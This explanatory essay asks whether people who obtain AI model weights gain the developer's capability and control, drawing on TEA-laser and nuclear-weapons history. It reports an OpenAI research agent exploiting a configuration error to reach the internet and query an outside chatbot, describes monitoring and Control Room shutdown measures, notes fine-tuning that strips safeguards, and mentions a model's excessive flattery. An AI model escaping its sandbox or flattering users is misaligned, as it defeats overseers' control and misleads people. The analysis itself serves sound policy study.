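# Can actors who obtain AI model weights use them without the know-how to control them?

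## What a copy of the weights contains and what stays with the developer

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model large amounts of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over and over. The organisation that trains the model, called the developer, saves the resulting weights as a set of files. Anyone who copies the files has the same model, but not the developer's engineers, computers or procedures.

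A holder, meaning a person or body that has a model's weights but did not train it, therefore has the finished model but not the people who made it. How much of the model's capability can the holder use, and how much of the ability to keep the model safe and obedient stays with the developer? The answers affect whether developers should publish weights, how much they should spend on guarding them, and what governments should expect from someone who steals a strong model. States and companies have faced comparable questions with nuclear weapons, biological agents and chemical plants, where some recipients got designs or equipment without the experience of the people who developed them.

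### How holders get weights, and what running them takes

Most holders of model weights download them. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading models by 6 to 12 months. Weights can also leak when someone who is allowed to have the files shares them without permission, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. An intruder or a disloyal employee can also steal them. How someone obtains the weights affects what they receive. An open release normally includes code, instructions and a description of the model's architecture, which is the order in which a program must combine the weights. A thief may get only the weights, or a version that the developer had not finished training.

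However someone obtains the weights, the developer cannot take the copy back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and returned users to the earlier version after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it cannot reach the copies already on other people's machines.

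Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. For a language model, a program splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with numbers. It multiplies and adds those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The developer's data centre and a holder's machine compute the same function, provided they use the same weights and combine the numbers in the same way.

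Meeting that condition takes some work. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive but not in the memory of a typical AI chip, so the model has to be split across several chips. The serving software (the programs that load the weights, format the input and return the output) has to manage this split and arrange the input in the format used in training. Mistakes in either task can lower the quality of the output without producing an error message, as people who ran open models soon found. A holder without suitable machines can rent time from an inference provider, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines as a service that hosts and runs AI models.

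A model's performance also depends partly on what surrounds the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Some of these refine the model for particular tasks by changing the weights, so a copy includes the benefit. Others let the model use more computing power while it works on an answer, and the holder of the copy must supply that power. To run the model as an agent, which uses tools to act over many steps with little human input, the holder must also provide the tools, the program that links them to the model, and the machines on which the agent acts.

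Someone who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning. This is further training, usually short and on a small set of examples, that turns *w* into a slightly different *w′* and so changes the model's behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model to teach it the firm's drafting style. Fine-tuning can also remove a behaviour that the developer deliberately added.

### Which safeguards are in the file

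A developer's safeguards are either trained into the weights or kept outside them. Trained-in safeguards are safe behaviours, such as refusing to help with a poisoning, and every copy of the weights has them. System-level safeguards are filters on input and output, monitoring, account bans, and staff who respond when something goes wrong. A copy of the weights includes none of these.

OpenAI's protections illustrate the division. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems.

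| Layer | What it does | Does a copy of the weights include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes the model behave as its developer intends | Yes, but a holder can train it away |
| Sandboxing | Limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach | No |
| Blocking safeguards | Judge users' requests and the model's actions, and stop dangerous ones | No |
| Monitoring and response | Finds unusual behaviour, investigates it and intervenes | No |

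According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while a model is still in research, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It relies more on alignment once employees and then the public start to use the model, though filters and monitoring stay in place. A copy of the weights includes only the alignment layer, which OpenAI does not trust by itself. Models in research have also not yet had all the safety training that OpenAI requires for release, so a thief who took one would probably get weaker trained-in safeguards than someone who downloaded a released model.

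The layers that stay with the developer consist of people and routines as much as software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

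An incident on 20 September 2026 tested the arrangement. An OpenAI research agent exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, then used it to ask an outside chatbot questions. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two further barriers. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) also describes an emergency system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room fails, the output of the most capable research models also stops.

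Anyone running a copy of the weights has a crude safeguard, because they can switch off their own machines. But they lack the developer's alarms and the experience to know which ones to take seriously. They can read the model's internal activity, which an ordinary OpenAI customer cannot do, so they could in principle build similar detectors. If the original model tends to state its intention to cheat in its visible reasoning, the copy will too, which makes it easier to monitor. But the holder would still have to build, staff and pay for the monitoring, and may well skip it if in a hurry.

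Casper and colleagues argue that someone who holds the weights can remove any model's built-in safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so protection against tampering can only make removal more laborious. They report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Filters that a developer ships alongside the weights are even weaker, because the holder can leave them off.

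### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A developer could publish its filters and the code of its monitoring system, but other things that stay behind are harder to hand over. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, can ride without being able to state the rules by which she keeps her balance, and this kind of knowledge is called tacit. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a more precise definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who had studied the tacit knowledge of nuclear weapons designers. Explicit knowledge takes the form of words or symbols, so people can transfer it "by impersonal means", including computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" and is hard to transfer without the people who have it.

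The classic case comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, whose paper *The TEA Set* (1974) followed laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one running in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The parts cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later did the same at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

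Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff. Four of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories involved a person moving for a long period. One British group built what was, as far as its members could see, an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. They could not explain why the copy did not work, and they gave up.

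Some of the difficulty arose because the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Yet a second British laboratory had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Experts also overlooked the inductance of a transformer, which people in the field then thought insignificant. It was the reason another group's laser worked, and a member of the Canadian laboratory could see this only because of his past experience.

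Collins allowed that someone might build the laser from publications alone, or reinvent it without them. Some of the missing knowledge was also secret rather than tacit, and a more forthcoming author could have published it. Laboratories competed, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contained enough to prove success but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Even so, when a later article did give scale drawings and part numbers, an American group first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

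Two kinds of know-how matter to someone who holds a model's weights, and each could be partly tacit. Operating know-how is the ability to make the model perform as well as it did for its developer. Control know-how is the ability to keep the model within its operator's intentions, notice when it strays, and stop it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can ask the developer or other users for help with either, but a thief cannot ask the developer.

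### What a malicious holder needs to control

People who discuss control of AI often mean preventing others from misusing it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that users who break the rules may lose access, and SC Media reported in late 2025 that the company might block output, send a prompt to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement. These measures protect the public from a developer's customers. Someone who obtains the weights in order to misuse them doesn't need such measures and loses nothing when they stay with the developer.

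Control can also mean getting the model to do what its operator wants. OpenAI defines alignment similarly, as making AI systems that "behave as intended" and are "responsive to human oversight". Criminals need this too. A gang that sets an agent to extort money from one company does not want it to invent results, attack the gang's own bank or abandon the job halfway. But the developer trained the model to follow the developer's intentions, which include refusing to help with extortion. The gang would want to remove the refusals and keep the rest of the training, and whether it can do so cleanly is a question for experiments.

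The remaining meaning of control is containment, which means limiting what the model can reach and being able to stop it. A malicious holder needs this too, if only for self-protection, although some would accept far more damage to bystanders than a developer would. Containment is hardly an issue for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it becomes a serious one for agents that can run programs and use networks.

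Leaving misuse prevention aside, there are four possible outcomes when someone obtains a model's weights. If both capability and control transfer, the holder has roughly what the developer had, without the developer's rules. If only capability transfers, the holder can use a strong model but cannot reliably keep it on task or notice when it goes wrong, and the harm may fall on the holder, the intended victims or bystanders. If only control transfers, the holder has a manageable model that performs worse than it did for its developer, for instance because of faulty serving software. If neither transfers, the model performs poorly and behaves erratically.

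These outcomes are matters of degree, and they are linked. A model that performs badly needs less containment. But a holder who starts with a weak, erratic model and then repairs the serving software may recover most of the capability without learning anything about control.

### A finished device or a blueprint

The TEA laser and most other historical cases may be poor guides to AI. The laboratories Collins studied were trying to build a laser from a description, and they struggled to shape the electrodes, arrange the parts and find out which details mattered. A file of weights is closer to a finished device than to a blueprint, because the developer has already done the training, which is the difficult manufacturing step.

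Collins records a case in which buying a finished device solved a problem that publications had not. Canadian firms had begun to sell complete TEA lasers, and the only British laboratory to buy one did so after failing to build its own. Weights are easier to pass on than any laser. They do not wear out, and a failed attempt to run them uses up no materials. The British group whose copy of a laser did not work could not find how it differed from the original, whereas two people with the same weights can compare their files bit by bit. If the files match and the results do not, the fault must lie in the hardware, software or settings, which narrows the search a great deal. Past failures to build a device from its plans are therefore weak evidence that someone with the weights would fail to use the model's capability.

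A finished device can still be hard to operate, however. One of Collins's respondents said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five, even for people who knew them well. Owning a device also does not teach the owner how to keep it within limits or what to do in an emergency. The closer precedents for control are cases in which someone took over a working weapon or plant without having to build it.

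## Nuclear weapons: what designs and documents did not pass on

After 1945, the Soviet Union and Britain each set out to copy an American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had stolen a description of the bomb, and Britain had scientists who had helped to design it, but both countries took longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. The Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on these histories in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that challenged the common belief that nuclear weapons can never be uninvented.

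That belief assumes that the knowledge sits in textbooks and reports, which will survive. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that explicit knowledge is practically permanent once enough people have stored it. But tacit knowledge decays when people stop practising it and disappears when the last of them die. Recovering it may be as hard as acquiring it the first time. So if weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, and everyone stopped that work for perhaps two generations, engineers who then found a complete set of drawings would still have to reinvent part of the weapon. To find out whether it does, MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with designers, and the records of later national programmes.

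### What the designers said

The physicists who planned Los Alamos thought that the hard part would be producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, and that the design would then be easy. In May 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans, made that autumn, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had turned out to be practical engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, but they thought the record suggested that it was tacit knowledge, the kind people gain through practice.

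Designers still relied on unwritten judgement even though, by the late 1980s, they had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated nuclear explosions. The two researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The designers said the programs were approximations that left out important physics. They counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the energy they measured in a test came within 25 percent of it. When theory, programs and test results did not settle a question, they used their judgement about which parts of a program to trust and which small changes mattered. One designer had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

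New designers learned by working beside senior ones. One interviewee said that a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States ranged from about 50 to about 70. Factories also depended on these designers. When a part was nicked or scratched, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the damage mattered. At Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, designers handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

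Some of this testimony came from people who were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and designers who said that computers could not replace experience were also defending their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this weakness themselves, but answered that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have had reason to exaggerate what their programs could do. A greater weakness is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Larger, simpler weapons tolerate more error, and the first weapons of other countries are better evidence about them.

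### The Soviet and British copies

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and detailed description of the type of bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the documents in the second half of 1945. His team put aside its own design because, as Khariton told The Independent, "here was a plan that had already been tested. It worked." The Nuclear Museum dates the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949, about four years after Khariton received the documents.

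Much of that time went on things that no drawing could supply, above all a plutonium industry in a country the war had devastated. But the design team also had more work than it expected. Khariton first asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. By his account, Soviet scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The scientists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, joined as Khariton's deputy. The finished bomb differed only slightly from the American one.

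The documents did save time, mainly because the Soviet team knew which approaches had worked and could pursue fewer of them in parallel. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research". The historian David Holloway believes stolen secrets cut months or even years off the programme, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives an estimate of six months to two years for the time Fuchs's material saved.

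After the Cold War, Soviet physicists and former intelligence officers argued over who deserved credit for the Soviet atomic bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the claim that the spies had been responsible for it. They had reputations to defend, but Vyacheslav Trubnikov, first deputy head of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, agreed with them even though he had reason to credit the spies. The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB West Was Used to Build Bomb* quotes him as saying that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it, and that Soviet scientists could not have understood what the spies brought home unless they were already close to the answer.

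More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. Only Fuchs had taken papers away, so when the British project began in 1947 they compiled a working manual from memory. They hoped it would let Britain duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially helpful because he had those papers and, thanks to his spying, remembered the work unusually well.

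The hope largely failed, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. The former Los Alamos staff could list the components and state the principle, but they had not worked on every part of the original project, and they knew what some components should be like without knowing how to make them. They had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were in American files. William Penney, the head of the project, changed the design in 1950 because of worries about the safety of carrying the weapon in an aircraft, and the team changed it again the following year. Planners in 1944 had expected fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

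Britain took about a year longer than the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, even though it had people who had worked at Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had none. This suggests that personal experience was not the main constraint. Resources probably explain the difference. Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority, while other British state bodies resisted releasing skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. The dates below, from MacKenzie and Spinardi, are therefore weak evidence about tacit knowledge unless one also knows what each country spent.

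| Programme | Began | First test | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No earlier weapon to learn from |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Fuchs's diagram and description, but no experienced staff |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Former Los Alamos staff and the manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design or designers |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet equipment and general training, and fragments of design data |

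Chinese engineers remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, two of them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use.

### How much of the delay was missing skill

Every country in the table had to produce fissile material while it worked on a design, so the dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi declined to estimate it. Producing the material may well have been the larger obstacle. The workforce building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford peaked at 45,000.

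The Livermore weapons laboratory opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data and to the American stock of fissile material, but its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the bomb's tower standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. But it had deliberately tried new designs, so its failures are weak evidence about how hard it is to copy an existing one. Pakistan offers better evidence. American officials said that China had given it the design of a bomb that China had already exploded, and later news reports added that China had supplied enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Pakistan still reportedly needed several years to master the design. If those reports are right, neither an unproven design nor a shortage of material can explain the delay.

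Other evidence points the other way. Foreign programmes seem to have succeeded at their first test, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted is hard to reconcile with a strong version of their thesis. Inexperienced people have also made much progress in designing a weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, a secret Livermore project that tested whether "a few capable physicists" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The three recruits knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons. However, they only had to design one, whereas the national programmes had most of their trouble with manufacturing.

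Later programmes could also buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent. From the mid-1970s, Iraq searched the literature thoroughly, obtained relevant software and bought specialised machinery from companies in several Western countries, but it still had no weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid disabled its reactor in 1981, which explains part of the delay, but the programme was also short of skilled people. Western experts thought the design it was considering was dangerously unstable.

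In 2013 Michael Aaron Dennis argued for a more modest version of the thesis in *The Less Apparent Component*, published in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Dennis called missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first and spend more time and money on trial and error, which gives other governments time to act. Dennis added that equipment can replace skill over the years. Laboratories first relied on a technician with "golden hands" to carry out PCR, a method of copying DNA, but now they buy a machine. Dennis had no access to classified material and drew on many of the same cases as MacKenzie and Spinardi, so the article contributes a clearer conclusion more than new evidence.

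Carrigan describes a small example of this slowing in Iran. Iran had the materials and instructions for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but a significant number of the centrifuges it built destroyed themselves. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a simple precaution that the assembly technicians had not known to take. Finding this out probably took weeks of work. Carrigan also found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreign weapons experts for significant work. They trained their own people, often by sending them to civilian nuclear laboratories abroad, which suggests that much of the necessary skill was available outside weapons programmes.

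MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion allows for most of this. They accepted that a later programme would know the task was possible and could draw on skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they also conceded that nothing in their research ruled out a group avoiding much of the work by settling for a crude device. "Uninvention" in their sense therefore means delay. After a long enough break, rebuilding an arsenal might take so much effort that other countries would notice in time, provided that governments also controlled fissile material and had reasons not to want the weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Ritchie uses the idea in this limited sense, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex.

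### Could an AI model supply the missing skill?

If a lack of skill mainly delays a weapons programme, a good enough adviser could reduce some of that delay. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that large language models may do this by guiding inexperienced staff through work that used to require an expert. A model trained to be good at mathematics, coding and science in general will also have some competence in weapons problems, even if its developers did not intend it. Allison and Herzog cite a contrary argument by Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did in the past. They reply that commercial AI is now so common that most states probably already have people who can use it.

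They then model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. Their index is RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), where *P* is the ability to evade detection and *D* is the ability to detect. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50. *P* then grows quickly and levels off towards 120, because even excellent advice does not remove material and physical limits. They compare doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months for *P*. If detection improves at its usual pace and states attempt secret programmes at a constant rate, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, *R*, is 0.17, 0.26 or 0.40, respectively. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*), which gives 16, 23 or 33 percent.

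Allison and Herzog call their model a heuristic, not a forecast. It also cannot settle whether AI passes on tacit knowledge, because their assumption about this is built into the growth rate of *P*. An AI model that has learned mainly from text is clearly at a disadvantage with skills that nobody wrote down. But much of what delayed the historical programmes was engineering that people in other industries understood, and a knowledgeable adviser might shorten the trial and error even where it could not replace it.

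All these programmes were trying to obtain a working weapon, and the date of the first test measures how quickly they did it, so they are evidence about whether capability transfers. None of them received a finished bomb, which would be a closer parallel to a file of weights. China nearly did, because the Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply a prototype but later refused. If the prototype had arrived, China would still have had to keep it safe and under its leaders' command, and the record of copied designs does not show how hard that would have been.

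## Nuclear weapons: whether new owners could keep them under control

A country with its first nuclear weapon has to keep it from exploding by accident and stop officers from firing it without orders, while still being able to fire it if its leaders decide to. A country learns little about any of this by building a bomb, and one that received a bomb ready-made would probably know even less. None of the nine states that now have nuclear weapons has ever caused an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion. Scholars have argued for more than forty years about whether that record is due to care or luck.

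### What controlling a nuclear weapon involves

Keeping nuclear weapons under control requires designing them not to detonate in a fire or a crash. It also requires custody rules and command procedures. Custody rules set out who holds a weapon in peacetime and whether its warhead is kept on a missile or stored separately. Command procedures set out who may order its use and how a crew checks that the order is genuine. Several states also appear to use permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Political leaders can then give soldiers the weapons without the ability to fire them.

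These measures can also hinder leaders who want to use the weapon. Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), describe an "always/never dilemma": weapons should always launch when the leadership orders it, and never without proper authority. If a president gives field commanders advance permission to fire, an enemy cannot disable the arsenal by killing the president, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. Keeping tight control of codes and warheads makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but a surprise attack may then destroy the weapons before anyone can use them.

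Every leader must eventually give up physical control of the weapons, because soldiers have to fire them. Arceneaux and Feaver therefore classify states by when this happens. Under delegative control, commanders can launch even in peacetime, though they may not have permission. Under conditional control, leaders give them this ability early in a crisis, as armies mobilise. Under assertive control, leaders wait until serious fighting has taken place.

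Delegative control depends almost entirely on military discipline. Conditional control is safer in peacetime, but giving lower commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons in a crisis is dangerous. An opponent may take the assembly of weapons for preparation to attack, and officers gain influence over nuclear decisions just when reliable information is scarce. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that giving lower commanders this ability early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

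### The dispute between Waltz and Sagan

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected new owners to keep their nuclear weapons under control. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981) sets three conditions for a force that deters attack: part of it must appear able to survive a first strike, it must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be protected from accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz thought small states could meet all three. He argued that they have "every incentive" to look after their weapons, because a stray warhead that hit another country would invite retaliation.

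Waltz also argued that small arsenals should be easier to manage. A state with ten real weapons and ten dummies, he suggested, could hide them without facing a superpower's command problems. Every existing nuclear power had once had crude forces, often when relations with its rivals were at their worst, and all had kept control. He argued that unstable governments seldom start nuclear programmes, because the work takes years of steady administration. Waltz conceded that a programme might outlast the stability in which it began, and that one side in a civil war might even fire a nuclear weapon at the other. He thought this would be a national tragedy but was unlikely to lead to an international war. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of Waltz's later work, described this as a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets".

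Waltz also assumed that the owners would be competent. A state without skilled scientists and engineers could not build the weapons, and one that bought them would have to hire technicians to maintain and control them. Narang and Sagan describe a similar obstacle for dictators who face few checks at home. These rulers are more likely to want the bomb. Although North Korea got it, they are less likely to succeed, because they weaken the institutions that a large scientific project needs.

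Downloading or stealing model weights is a much weaker test of skill, because running a model takes far less skill than training one. Waltz's argument from incentives is also less convincing when the holder can hide. A government fears retaliation because other governments know where to find it, but a criminal group may expect to stay anonymous while strangers suffer the damage.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued against Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. His case starts from the fact that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies, rather than statesmen, control the weapons, as a summary on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page explains. Sagan's argument does not require leaders to be irrational. Organisations follow routines even where the routines don't fit, and they have their own interests. Armed forces usually want money,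 autonomy and command over how they use force. A government may care most about avoiding accidents, while the officers of a missile unit care most about being ready to launch.

Sagan therefore expected accidents and unauthorised acts that no national leader wanted. New owners might also have less room for error than the United States and the Soviet Union had. Many would build their weapons in secret, and some would have a hostile neighbour only minutes away by missile. Sagan also expected armies that ran their countries to become less competent at military work, including managing nuclear weapons.

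In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver (1992) tried to explain why control would differ from one new owner to another. Reliable data were scarce, so Feaver reasoned from the pressures that any such state would face. One was time-urgency, meaning how quickly a state believes it must be able to use its weapons. A small country with few weapons and a nuclear-armed neighbour may fear losing all its weapons in a first strike, and so may give commanders control in advance. New owners would also have less money than the superpowers for safe storage and reliable communications, although they could learn from the superpowers' experience.

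### Accidents and near misses in the oldest programmes

Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence for Waltz than it may seem, because it is compatible with a considerable risk. If all the nuclear states together had a 1 percent chance of such an explosion each year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) similarly called the debate unfair, since a single disaster would prove Sagan's point, whereas no number of quiet years can finally prove Waltz's. Smaller failures are more common, so they are better evidence of how well organisations control their weapons.

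The United States had the most money and experience, but it was slow to adopt locks for its nuclear weapons. President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection of declassified records, lists a June 1962 memorandum on permissive links, as the locks were called, for nuclear weapons in NATO. That was almost 17 years after the first American nuclear test. In March 1963 the government gave the lock project the highest national priority.

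Much of the concern was about weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on those aircraft, according to a National Security Archive briefing reproduced in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. Another fear was that front-line commanders would decide for themselves to fire if a larger conventional force overran them.

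The armed forces resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and worried that a faulty lock might disable a warhead in a crisis, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Permissive action link*. Some weapons also got locks later than others. In August 1963, the US Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for its long-range Minuteman missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

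The U.S. president also did not have sole control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published records from the early 1960s showing that presidents gave top commanders advance authority to use the weapons in certain emergencies. Presidents did this to make sure that the country could retaliate, and they deliberately accepted a greater risk that the weapons would be used when they should not be. Even so, the most experienced owner did not keep the kind of tight central control that people often demand of new ones.

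Accidents with nuclear weapons were frequent. A Defense Department list that the National Security Archive highlighted in 2013 contains 32 of them. In the 1960s, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain and near Thule in Greenland. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which suggests that the design of the weapons often limited the damage when something else failed. But so many accidents suggest that an owner's incentive to be careful is not enough to prevent them.

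Sagan found more troubling cases in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Staff at a missile site in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch without the outside approval the system was meant to require. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, a crew went ahead with a test launch, although Soviet observers could have mistaken it for an attack. The Montana case supports Sagan's theory particularly well because the staff bypassed a safeguard to be readier for war, which required no disloyalty or irrationality.

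Leaders can also lose control by misreading an opponent. In November 1983 American officials saw Soviet forces in East Germany go on alert during a NATO exercise. According to NukeWatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, an American photograph of 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert at one base, a week after the Soviet air force there had stood down from normal flying. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The danger was that leaders would give a genuine order for a mistaken reason, which better locks would not have prevented.

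The United States built its own nuclear weapons and still took decades to learn how to control them, so a country that received an early American bomb would have received few proven methods of control with it. Someone who steals a new AI model before its developer has learned how it fails could face the same problem.

### How the newer nuclear states arranged control

Arceneaux and Feaver compared eight states, leaving out the United States and Russia. Their findings, summarised below, rest on public sources and are uncertain for the more secretive countries.

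| State | When commanders become able to fire | Custody in peacetime | Locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Able in peacetime | Submarine crews hold complete missiles on patrol | None |
| France | Probably able in peacetime during the Cold War; less clear since | Armed forces held tactical weapons in the Cold War | The president had a code, but crews could apparently launch without it |
| China | Late in a crisis | Warheads stored away from missiles | Probably |
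| Israel | Apparently late in a crisis | Warheads probably stored away from aircraft and land missiles | Probably since the 1980s |
| South Africa, until 1991 | Late in a crisis | Each bomb in two halves, in separate vaults | Mechanical |
| India | Late in a crisis | Traditionally in separate parts, but some newer missiles come with warheads attached | Probably |
| Pakistan | Early in a crisis | Partly disassembled and away from missiles | Simple code locks |
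| North Korea | Probably early in a crisis | A ruling-party committee holds the warheads | No evidence of any |

South Africa comes closest to what Waltz expected. It had only six bombs. To gain access to them, the president had to send orders to two ministers, who passed codes down parallel chains that included the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company. Pakistan also took control seriously. Khan (2020) reports that after the tests of 1998, Pakistan's policymakers gave setting out a command system priority over declaring a nuclear doctrine, whereas India did the opposite.

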